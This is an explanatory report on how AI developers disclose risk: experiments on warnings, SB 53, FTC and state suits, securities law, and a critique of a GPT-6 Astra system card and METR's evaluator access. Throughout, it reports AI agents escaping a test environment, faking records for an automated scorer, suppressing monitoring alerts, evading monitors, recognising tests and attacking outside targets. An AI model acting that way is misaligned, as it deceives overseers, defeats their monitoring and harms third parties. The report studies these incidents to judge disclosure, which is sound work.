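In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to the Hugging Face break-in, and ending with future catastrophes. Focus groups like these can't show how much a message changes opinion. The recommended summary of the break-in describes the OpenAI model as "engaging in deception" but omits METR's distinction between faking records to fool an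 automated scorer and trying to deceive people.

### Detailed warnings to chatbot users

Of these experiments, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a real risk disclosure. The researchers randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" under a simulated chatbot. The other four first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some of these groups read about risks specific to health, and some also read an explanation of how language models work.

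The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45). Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones did, by a further d of 0.26. Explaining how the models work had a slightly smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Confidence instead fell slightly, from 3.97 to 3.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who knew least about AI started with the most trust and lost the most trust, without becoming more confident about when to rely on it. People who knew more about AI were more confident if they had read the cards.

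The cards made AI less attractive than before, relative to an ordinary web search, for medical questions and for help with an impairment, but hardly less attractive for emotional companionship. People still preferred AI for companionship, even though emotional attachment was one of the problems OpenAI had measured among ChatGPT users.

A warning can therefore lower trust without informing readers, if it only makes them more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether people would make better decisions, because Zhou and colleagues measured confidence and didn't ask participants to tell good answers from bad ones. Participants also answered soon after reading several examples of failures, so the effect on trust may fade with time.

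### Warnings from companies, and readers in government

Readers may discount a warning from a company that could profit from it, or believe it more because the company seems to be speaking against its own interest. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in China in April 2026 designed to measure how reactions to a warning differ by source. In it, 635 adults read a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists and governments.

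Zhang has published the raw data with a description of the design but not of the results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two sources only if the effect size (Cohen's d) was about 0.4 or more. It could easily have missed a smaller penalty for company sources.

Surveys offer indirect evidence on credibility. Researchers affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubt that AI scientists are prudent. The survey asked about scientists rather than companies and did not test how people react to a particular warning.

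The largest experiment on lawmakers measured whether they would engage with AI policy, not how they judge the risks of AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices received a story, some expert information and some only background on the think tank. The stories included the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error and the growing competition between the United States and China, as the researchers described in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

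Compared with the background email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. Ethical and economic themes worked equally well. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks, webinar registrations and attendance, so the results show that a story can get an office's attention just as well as a fact sheet can. The study did not measure whether anyone there came to see AI as more or less dangerous, and staff may have clicked the links rather than the person the email was addressed to.

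None of these experiments tested whether the wording of a company's risk report changes how dangerous legislators or regulators think the model is. The clinicians who read the cancer abstracts are probably the nearest comparison for technical staff in government. They were used to judging evidence, but a slanted summary still shifted their ratings a little.

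## Laws on misleading statements about AI risk

Every sentence in a slanted summary can be true, so a law that banned only false statements would miss much of what critics of AI companies complain about. Most of the laws that apply to these companies also cover misleading statements. They differ in whom they protect, how much they require companies to publish, and whether an honest mistake is a defence.

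### California's SB 53

In September 2025 California became the first American state to enact a law specifically about the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers, those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to make any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

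The act doesn't define "misleading", but the word would be redundant alongside "false" if it covered only false statements, so a true statement that leaves out something important can probably break the law. An exaggerated warning can too, since the ban applies to overstating a catastrophic risk as well as understating it.

An exception covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. Suppose a developer made Reflection's mistake with Beam and inferred from a tiny trial that its model gives novices no material help with biological weapons. Its staff might honestly believe this, but the company would still have to show that the inference was reasonable. Publishing the numbers next to the claim, as Reflection did, would probably help its defence.

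Anthropic's summary of the Fable 5 card would be harder to prosecute. Its phrase "roughly comparable" was defensible as an average, and the worse sabotage result appeared later in the same document, on page 130. A prosecutor would have to show that the summary misled readers about a catastrophic risk even though the document disclosed that result.

The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's figures on distressed ChatGPT users fall outside this definition, however the company presents them,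 because any harm is spread over many separate conversations.

### What SB 53 makes companies publish

A ban on misleading statements doesn't stop a company from staying silent, so SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card.

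This would have ruled out some of what happened in spring 2025, assuming the models were above the computing threshold. Google could not have released Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone weeks before publishing its test results. The act exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but a free public release hardly fits that description, even if the company calls it experimental. OpenAI could not have justified its decision not to report on GPT-4.1 by saying that its other models were more capable, because the act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

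The summaries that the act requires don't have to include a comparison with humans, a description of how testers got the model's best performance, or a score that would have changed the company's conclusion. A report could therefore meet the legal requirement and still do badly on the STREAM checklist.

SB 53 does more to limit secrecy. A developer can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. This would give readers some idea whether information was removed for commercial or security reasons. But the rule covers only redactions, so a company doesn't have to explain why it left a result out of its summary entirely.

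The public gets much less information about models that companies use in-house. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from this use, normally every three months, and the state keeps these summaries confidential. A late amendment removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

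Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, but it might qualify under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. That category applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether faking records for an automated scorer meets that test.

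Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The late amendments that added the good-faith exception also cut this maximum from $10 million. The smallest company that counts as large has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, so a company might lose more by delaying a launch than by paying the fine. The penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on misleading statements, but the act sets no fine for breaking it.

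### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, which covered knowing omissions as well as misleading statements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended act allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, a difference that MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* had pointed out in the earlier versions.

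A short deadline gets a warning to officials sooner, but the first account may be wrong or incomplete, as OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in was. California deals with this by letting developers amend their reports.

In the European Union, companies give their fullest account of a model's risks to the regulator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Before releasing one of the most advanced models, a signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report. The report has to justify accepting the remaining risks and describe the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. Stein-Perlman had complained that companies' public reports lacked this kind of reasoning.

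The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that answer its formal requests with incomplete or misleading information, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This rule clearly covers answers that are true but selective, but it protects officials. The public is entitled only to a summary of a company's risk report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Someone who reads only that summary can't tell whether it fairly represents the full report.

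### Consumer protection and the Federal Trade Commission

American consumer law predates AI and is better suited to dealing with selective emphasis. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The consultant Markus Brinsa explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) that a practice can be deceptive if an important statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it.

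Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim. The commission also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so good faith is no defence, as it can be under California's SB 53. A company that put a reassuring claim in large type and the exceptions in an appendix would therefore be at greater legal risk under consumer law than under SB 53.

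But the claim has to matter to consumers. A business choosing a model for a counselling app could reasonably rely on Anthropic's statement that it had "largely dealt with" a decline in responses about self-harm. A system card's statement about biological weapons is less likely to affect which chatbot people buy, even if it matters to legislators.

On September 30, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC News report that the investigation concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts. These could include safety statements, but the FTC had not specified which products or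 conduct it was examining. By mid-October it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026).

The commission also planned to ask METR for information. Unlike ordinary readers, a regulator who saw METR's private draft on the Hugging Face attack could judge whether OpenAI's cuts changed the overall impression it gave. But companies might become less willing to give evaluators access if regulators can later demand the evaluators' notes.

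### Eight states and ChatGPT

On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others.

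*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accusing the company of "lying to Iowans". Prosecutors, like companies, choose their words for effect, and "lying" implies that OpenAI knew its statements were false, which is more than consumer law generally requires a state to prove.

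OpenAI could use its October 2025 figures on users in distress to show that it had told the public about the problem. The states could respond that the figures show OpenAI knew how many people were at risk, and that it never published how often ChatGPT responded badly in ordinary use. A court that accepts the states' reasoning would be punishing OpenAI for an omission, although most of what it published may have been accurate.

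The eight states' suits against OpenAI could cost the company far more than a penalty under SB 53. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and they sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in, after opening a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena in late September. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community), not SB 53. Both are much older, and neither requires a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

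Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies and ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's July description of "a highly isolated environment" is the kind of statement at issue. Whether that description was misleading may depend on what the company knew, and different people there knew about different warning signs.

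In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading. Pusateri also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the attack. These are a better reply to the charge of secrecy, but they came out after the assurances and can't make them accurate.

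The complaint has some framing of its own. Its introduction reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", without giving the number of tests or explaining what counts as losing control. Eighty serious escapes in a few hundred tests would be far more alarming than 80 minor ones in several hundred thousand. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details about all the incidents it knows of, so the missing context may be partly the company's fault.

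### Half-truths in securities law

Securities law distinguishes most clearly between silence and a misleading statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court heard a case about a company that stored high-sulphur fuel oil and had not told investors about an approaching international limit on sulphur in ship fuel. The company's share price fell by about 41% when it announced a drop in its storage business. An investor sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which bans making false statements and leaving out facts needed to keep other statements from being misleading.

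The court decided unanimously that silence alone does not break this rule, even if other rules required the company to speak, but that a half-truth does. The justices compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert, which is true but leaves them with a false belief.

Under Rule 10b-5(b), an AI developer that reassures investors takes on some responsibility for what its statement leaves out. A company does not break the rule by saying nothing to investors about its tests for sabotage. But if it tells them its new model is as safe as the last one, knowing that sabotage rose sharply in an important test, they may have a case. They would still have to show that the omission was material and that the company acted with intent or recklessness.

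A company has less freedom to stay silent when it first sells shares to the public, as Anthropic filed to do in October 2026. A different law covers the registration statement that a company files for the sale. Under that law, investors can also sue if the statement omits a required fact. The rules require companies to discuss, among other things, the main factors that make the investment risky.

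Courts have also objected to describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Facebook had warned them its users' data might be misused when it knew the firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. The same objection could apply to an AI developer's filings. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 sometimes took destructive actions. If a company published such a finding and then said in a filing only that its models "could" take such actions, it would be telling investors less than it had told its customers. The company might reply that investors already knew because the card was public.

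### Boilerplate and silence

The usual objection to such laws is that they make companies use guarded legal language or say nothing. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one objection was that any risk of a statement being ruled misleading gives companies a reason to avoid the subject of catastrophe altogether, since saying nothing in interviews or blog posts would be safer.

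Annual securities filings are a useful place to check whether legal liability deters companies from discussing AI risk, because false or incomplete filings can lead to lawsuits and fines. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* covers more than 30,000 filings by over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Liability did not stop companies from raising the subject, at least in a document where the law requires them to discuss major risks.

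The worry about boilerplate has more support. In 2024 companies wrote an average of only 2.7 different sentences about AI risk, and many disclosures were generic or didn't explain how the company was reducing the risk. About a quarter of all companies listed AI among their risks without mentioning it in the description of their business. Some may have had a good reason, such as a competitor's use of AI, but a warning that almost any company could copy gives investors little information. If 90% of companies with a serious AI problem and 80% of the others include the same sentence, its likelihood ratio is 1.125, so an investor who thought a serious problem was 20% likely should raise that estimate only to 22%.

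The study can't show that liability caused the vague wording, because AI became much more prominent during those five years and there was no comparison group of companies that could write without legal risk. Most of the companies studied use AI rather than develop leading models. Earlier research found that companies wrote more about cybersecurity risks after regulators issued new guidance, though researchers disagree about whether the disclosures got better. Companies often under-reported climate risks until regulators forced them to say more.

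Companies' voluntary statements are probably more vulnerable. Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the claim that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. According to Boone, Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A cautious lawyer could conclude that OpenAI would have been better off publishing neither, and would have deleted the admission in its August blog post that early signals should have led to an earlier response.

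Staying silent would mainly have weakened the claim that OpenAI misled people. The nuisance claim would have remained, because it concerns what the company's agents did and the danger they created. SB 53 reduces the incentive to stay silent by requiring a minimum report and protecting reasonable statements made in good faith. But that protection applies only to SB 53's own ban on misleading statements, so a state can still use a candid and accurate disclosure as evidence under its other laws.

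## Tests for judging whether a risk disclosure informs

Readers have to judge a new system card when it comes out, usually without the data behind it. Courts decide whether a company misled people only after somebody sues, often long after the statement was published. Researchers outside the AI industry have proposed rules for communicating evidence honestly, and most of these rules can be adapted to AI companies.

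### Existing rules for communicating evidence

In 2020 Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman, Sander van der Linden, Theresa Marteau and David Spiegelhalter published five rules for evidence communication in *Nature*. They advised experts to inform rather than persuade, offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and warn people about misinformation they are likely to meet. Freeman, van der Linden and Spiegelhalter also worked on the experiments in which a numerical range hardly reduced readers' trust.

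These rules suit a public body that wants people to make up their own minds. A company with a model to sell may not want that, and readers can't observe its intentions. A usable test therefore has to rely on what readers can check in the document, such as whether it gives a margin of error.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that publishing more information doesn't by itself help people decide whom to trust. She served on the working group for a 2012 Royal Society report, *Science as an Open Enterprise*, which recommended that scientists make their data accessible, intelligible, usable and assessable. Information is assessable if readers can judge how reliable it is. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 was accessible to anyone, but some of its best benchmark scores depended on internal software, so outsiders couldn't assess them.

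A third set of criteria, written for policymakers, comes from *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The brief suggests asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. It separates things testers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. Its main example is GPQA, a test of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer questions of this kind, but poor evidence of graduate-level reasoning in general, which some developers have claimed based on such scores. Risk claims can go wrong in the same way, because "safe" and "aligned" are at least as abstract as "intelligent".

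### Eight tests

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| The claim could prove false | "The model ignored a block in fewer than 1% of runs" | "Our safeguards are robust" |
| It has a denominator and a comparison | "12 failures in 2,000 runs, against 30 for the last model" | "60% fewer failures" |
| It states the test conditions | "84% of runs in which the model had no honest way out" | "84% of runs" |
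| It explains the reasoning from result to conclusion | "It scored below most experts, and a higher score would have triggered safeguards" | "It is on the cusp" |
| Unfavourable results are as prominent as favourable ones | The summary puts the largest decline beside the largest gain | The decline is on page 130 and the summary says "comparable" |
| It lists unreported tests | "We ran 14 tests, report 11 and withhold three for security" | A list of good results with no total |
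| Someone else can check the evidence | An outside body repeated the test or read the records | "Internal testing confirms this" |
| Every audience gets the same account, with corrections marked | The advertisement and the card give the same rate, and dated notes mark changes | Customers read that the model "does" misbehave and investors that it "could" |

The first and fourth tests adapt the Stanford questions, and the fifth is a stricter version of the *Nature* rule on balance. The requirement for outside checks comes from the Royal Society's term "assessable". For chemical and biological evaluations, the STREAM checklist covers several of these tests in much more detail.

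Counting how many of the eight tests a disclosure passes would tell readers little, because some tests are much easier to pass than others. Any company can describe the conditions under which it tested its model without risking much. Naming in advance the result that would change its mind is riskier, because that result may turn up. The developer of a dangerous model will find this harder than describing test conditions, so doing it is stronger evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

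### "Our most aligned model"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had delayed after the Hugging Face break-in. In the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company called the model "our most aligned model" and "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". An aligned model does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set.

"Most aligned" has no agreed unit, so it would be hard to prove false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a narrower claim that tests could contradict. It says Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and specifically better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. Calling Astra the most aligned model in the world requires comparing it with other companies' models, and OpenAI hardly did that. Only one of the six rows in the launch post's table of alignment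 results includes competitors. That row reports OpenAI's own test of safe computer use, where lower is better. Astra scored 2.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 11.5%. The table has no score for Google's model.

The card does well at reporting denominators. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had both models, Astra and Sol, write the next step in a simulation. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the flags are roughly independent, Astra's true flag rate is probably between 30% and 69% lower than Sol's. Astra also had minor flags on fewer tasks (13.6%, compared with 19.5% for Sol), but it was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

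OpenAI also stated the main test conditions. It ran many of the alignment tests without its usual safeguards and chose tasks likely to provoke bad behaviour. These conditions make the improvement look larger than it will be for most customers. Without extra protection, Sol's score on the computer-use test was nine times Astra's (22.0% against 2.4%). When a second model checked risky commands, it was only 2.4 times Astra's (4.3% against 1.8%).

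The launch post omits an important condition: how often Astra recognized that it was being tested. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI checked whether this explained the result by removing every task in which either model had shown signs of awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But Apollo Research, which tested Astra for three days, found that at the highest reasoning setting it expressed awareness of the evaluation in half of the samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction.

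A more serious gap in the reasoning is that some of the fall in flags could be a fall in detection. OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour in the coding simulation by judging the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra writes down less of its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The monitor's detection rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for Sol to explain the whole improvement. That would be a big drop, and Astra also does better on several tests that don't depend on written reasoning, so the improvement is probably real, though perhaps smaller than the 53% that OpenAI reports.

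OpenAI did not say in the alignment section what result would have stopped it from calling Astra better aligned. It wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new kinds of evidence, but didn't give the limit.

The Astra card presents risk findings more prominently than Anthropic's card for Fable 5 does. One of the seven points in the Astra card's opening overview is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The launch post also mentions this, but only after many favourable results.

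Neither the overview nor the launch post includes the most alarming result from outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation that seemed to have internet access by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, which included inventing identities to get harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. The institute did not yet know how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting that it was in a simulation. The result counts against the launch post's statement that Astra "excels at exercising care" and "respecting task boundaries", but it doesn't contradict the claim that Astra is better than Sol, because the card gives no figure for Sol on this test.

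The news site Transformer read the same card as describing a dangerously capable model that researchers can't understand or confidently control. Most of the evidence doesn't support a reading that strong, because OpenAI's testers had usually told Astra to evade the monitors. But OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew it was being monitored, which Sol had not done.

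OpenAI disclosed some gaps in its testing. None of its measurements covered one user's agents communicating with each other, although staff had noticed this behaviour internally. But in the alignment section, OpenAI does not list any tests that it ran but did not report, or say that there were none.

Outsiders can't repeat the coding simulation because it uses OpenAI employees' private work. The institute and Apollo ran their own tests, which are better than nothing but cover a narrow range of behaviour. According to METR's list of updates, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

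The launch post and the card give different figures for one test, in which OpenAI planted a decoy outside the assigned target. Astra never attacked the decoy, while Sol attacked it 48% of the time according to the launch post and 55.4% according to the card. The card's figure is for the highest reasoning setting, which may explain the difference, but readers have to guess. The card's dated change log is good practice. On September 9, for example, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in a test doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Readers needed that warning on launch day, when OpenAI was promoting a failure rate of 0%.

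### The claim rewritten

A version that passes more of the tests could read like this:

> In our tests, GPT-6 Astra overstepped its limits less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, our monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The real improvement may be smaller, because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor and it more often recognizes that it is being tested. In hacking simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 runs when its instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. We have compared Astra with other companies' models on only one of our alignment tests. We would withdraw our claim that Astra oversteps less often than Sol if a monitor that worked equally well on both models found no difference.

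The last sentence is invented, because OpenAI gave no such condition. Everything else comes from what it published. An adequate headline would be "Astra oversteps less often than Sol in our tests but is harder to monitor". It is still favourable to Astra and includes the finding that most weakens the evidence.

### Evidence or verdicts

Any reader can notice when a disclosure gives a percentage without a denominator. Only people given access by the company can check whether a monitor missed something, and they can publish their evidence or only their conclusions.

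Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that plans for outsiders to "verify" companies' safety claims are premature because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Since there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, Cotra thinks outside investigators should work like scientists, testing ideas about the risk and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but not that they had made the right judgement calls.

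Cotra expected three benefits. Companies rarely share safety methods with competitors in private, for social and legal reasons, so they learn from each other mostly through public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the argument. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

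Cotra accepted that redactions and limited staff make full openness impossible, and noted that METR had not published its prompts from the Hugging Face investigation. Still, Cotra thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as its authors. This seems a little generous, since OpenAI allowed METR to print only 30 of the more than 100 quotations in its private draft.

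### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR now had access like that of Anthropic's own employees and would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

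Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had agreed to under older terms. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was less to remove.

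METR's next assessment drew on much more evidence, but readers saw much less of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Cotra wanted readers to be able to form their own view in cases like this, but they mostly had to accept METR's.

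METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This comes close to passing the test on unreported results, even though the evidence itself stayed secret. Audit cards, a format Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, would make such statements routine by having evaluators describe who they are, what access they had and who reviewed their work.

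A month before the new arrangement began, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

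The ban on vetoes deals with only part of this criticism, because Anthropic can still end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that a staff survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These disagreements can't show whether METR would publish a much more damaging finding if doing so might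 lead Anthropic to end its access.

Access alone isn't enough. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reported.

### What Robinson said on leaving

Employees have access that outsiders must negotiate for. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety reports, resigned after three and a half years at the company. He called its culture "broken" in an *Atlantic* essay on October 3 and again a week later in an NPR interview (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

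Robinson wrote that OpenAI's practice of fixing problems after release, which the company calls iterative deployment, "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes these passages and notes that he cited the Hugging Face break-in. According to The News International, he wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

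A company can describe its evaluations accurately and still release models too quickly, and a reader who applied all eight tests to its report would not discover the haste. Robinson could see it because he worked at OpenAI. His account is one person's view and OpenAI disputes it, but it is a good reason to ask how long staff had to consider the results, a question included in STREAM.

### Checklists and safetywashing

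Robinson thought the problem was the culture rather than a missing rule, which leads to a common objection to checklists, that a company can satisfy every item without making anything safer. A developer could state the conditions of an easy test, give its denominator, invite an outsider to repeat it and then announce that the model is safe. This would be safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary or inadequate work as a contribution to safety, as greenwashing does for the environment.

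The objection is right about any checklist that people fill in without judging the answers. The best protection is the Stanford question of whether the test matches the claim, because an easy test can support only a modest claim, however well the company documents it. METR made this kind of criticism of a staff survey that Anthropic had reported, explaining why the survey was too weak to justify how much Anthropic relied on it.

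For now, though, missing information is a much more common problem than empty compliance. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-and-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time, so a second organization's result is often worth having.

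Most of these tests measure ability rather than danger, and reporting their settings in full wouldn't make them relevant to any risk. But Reuel and colleagues also noticed that checklists have been little used, partly because they make developers enter the same information again. Their evaluation cards avoid this by gathering what developers and testers have already published and marking what is missing. Because someone else fills in the cards, a company also has fewer opportunities to safetywash them.

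### Evidence that could help attackers

Full evidence about a dangerous ability can help people misuse it, and no company should publish a working attack to prove that its model can write one. Most of the eight tests don't require publishing such details. OpenAI could report 60 attacks in 499 runs without printing any of the malicious code. The prominence of a finding, corrections to it and the reasoning behind a conclusion seldom involve anything an attacker could use.

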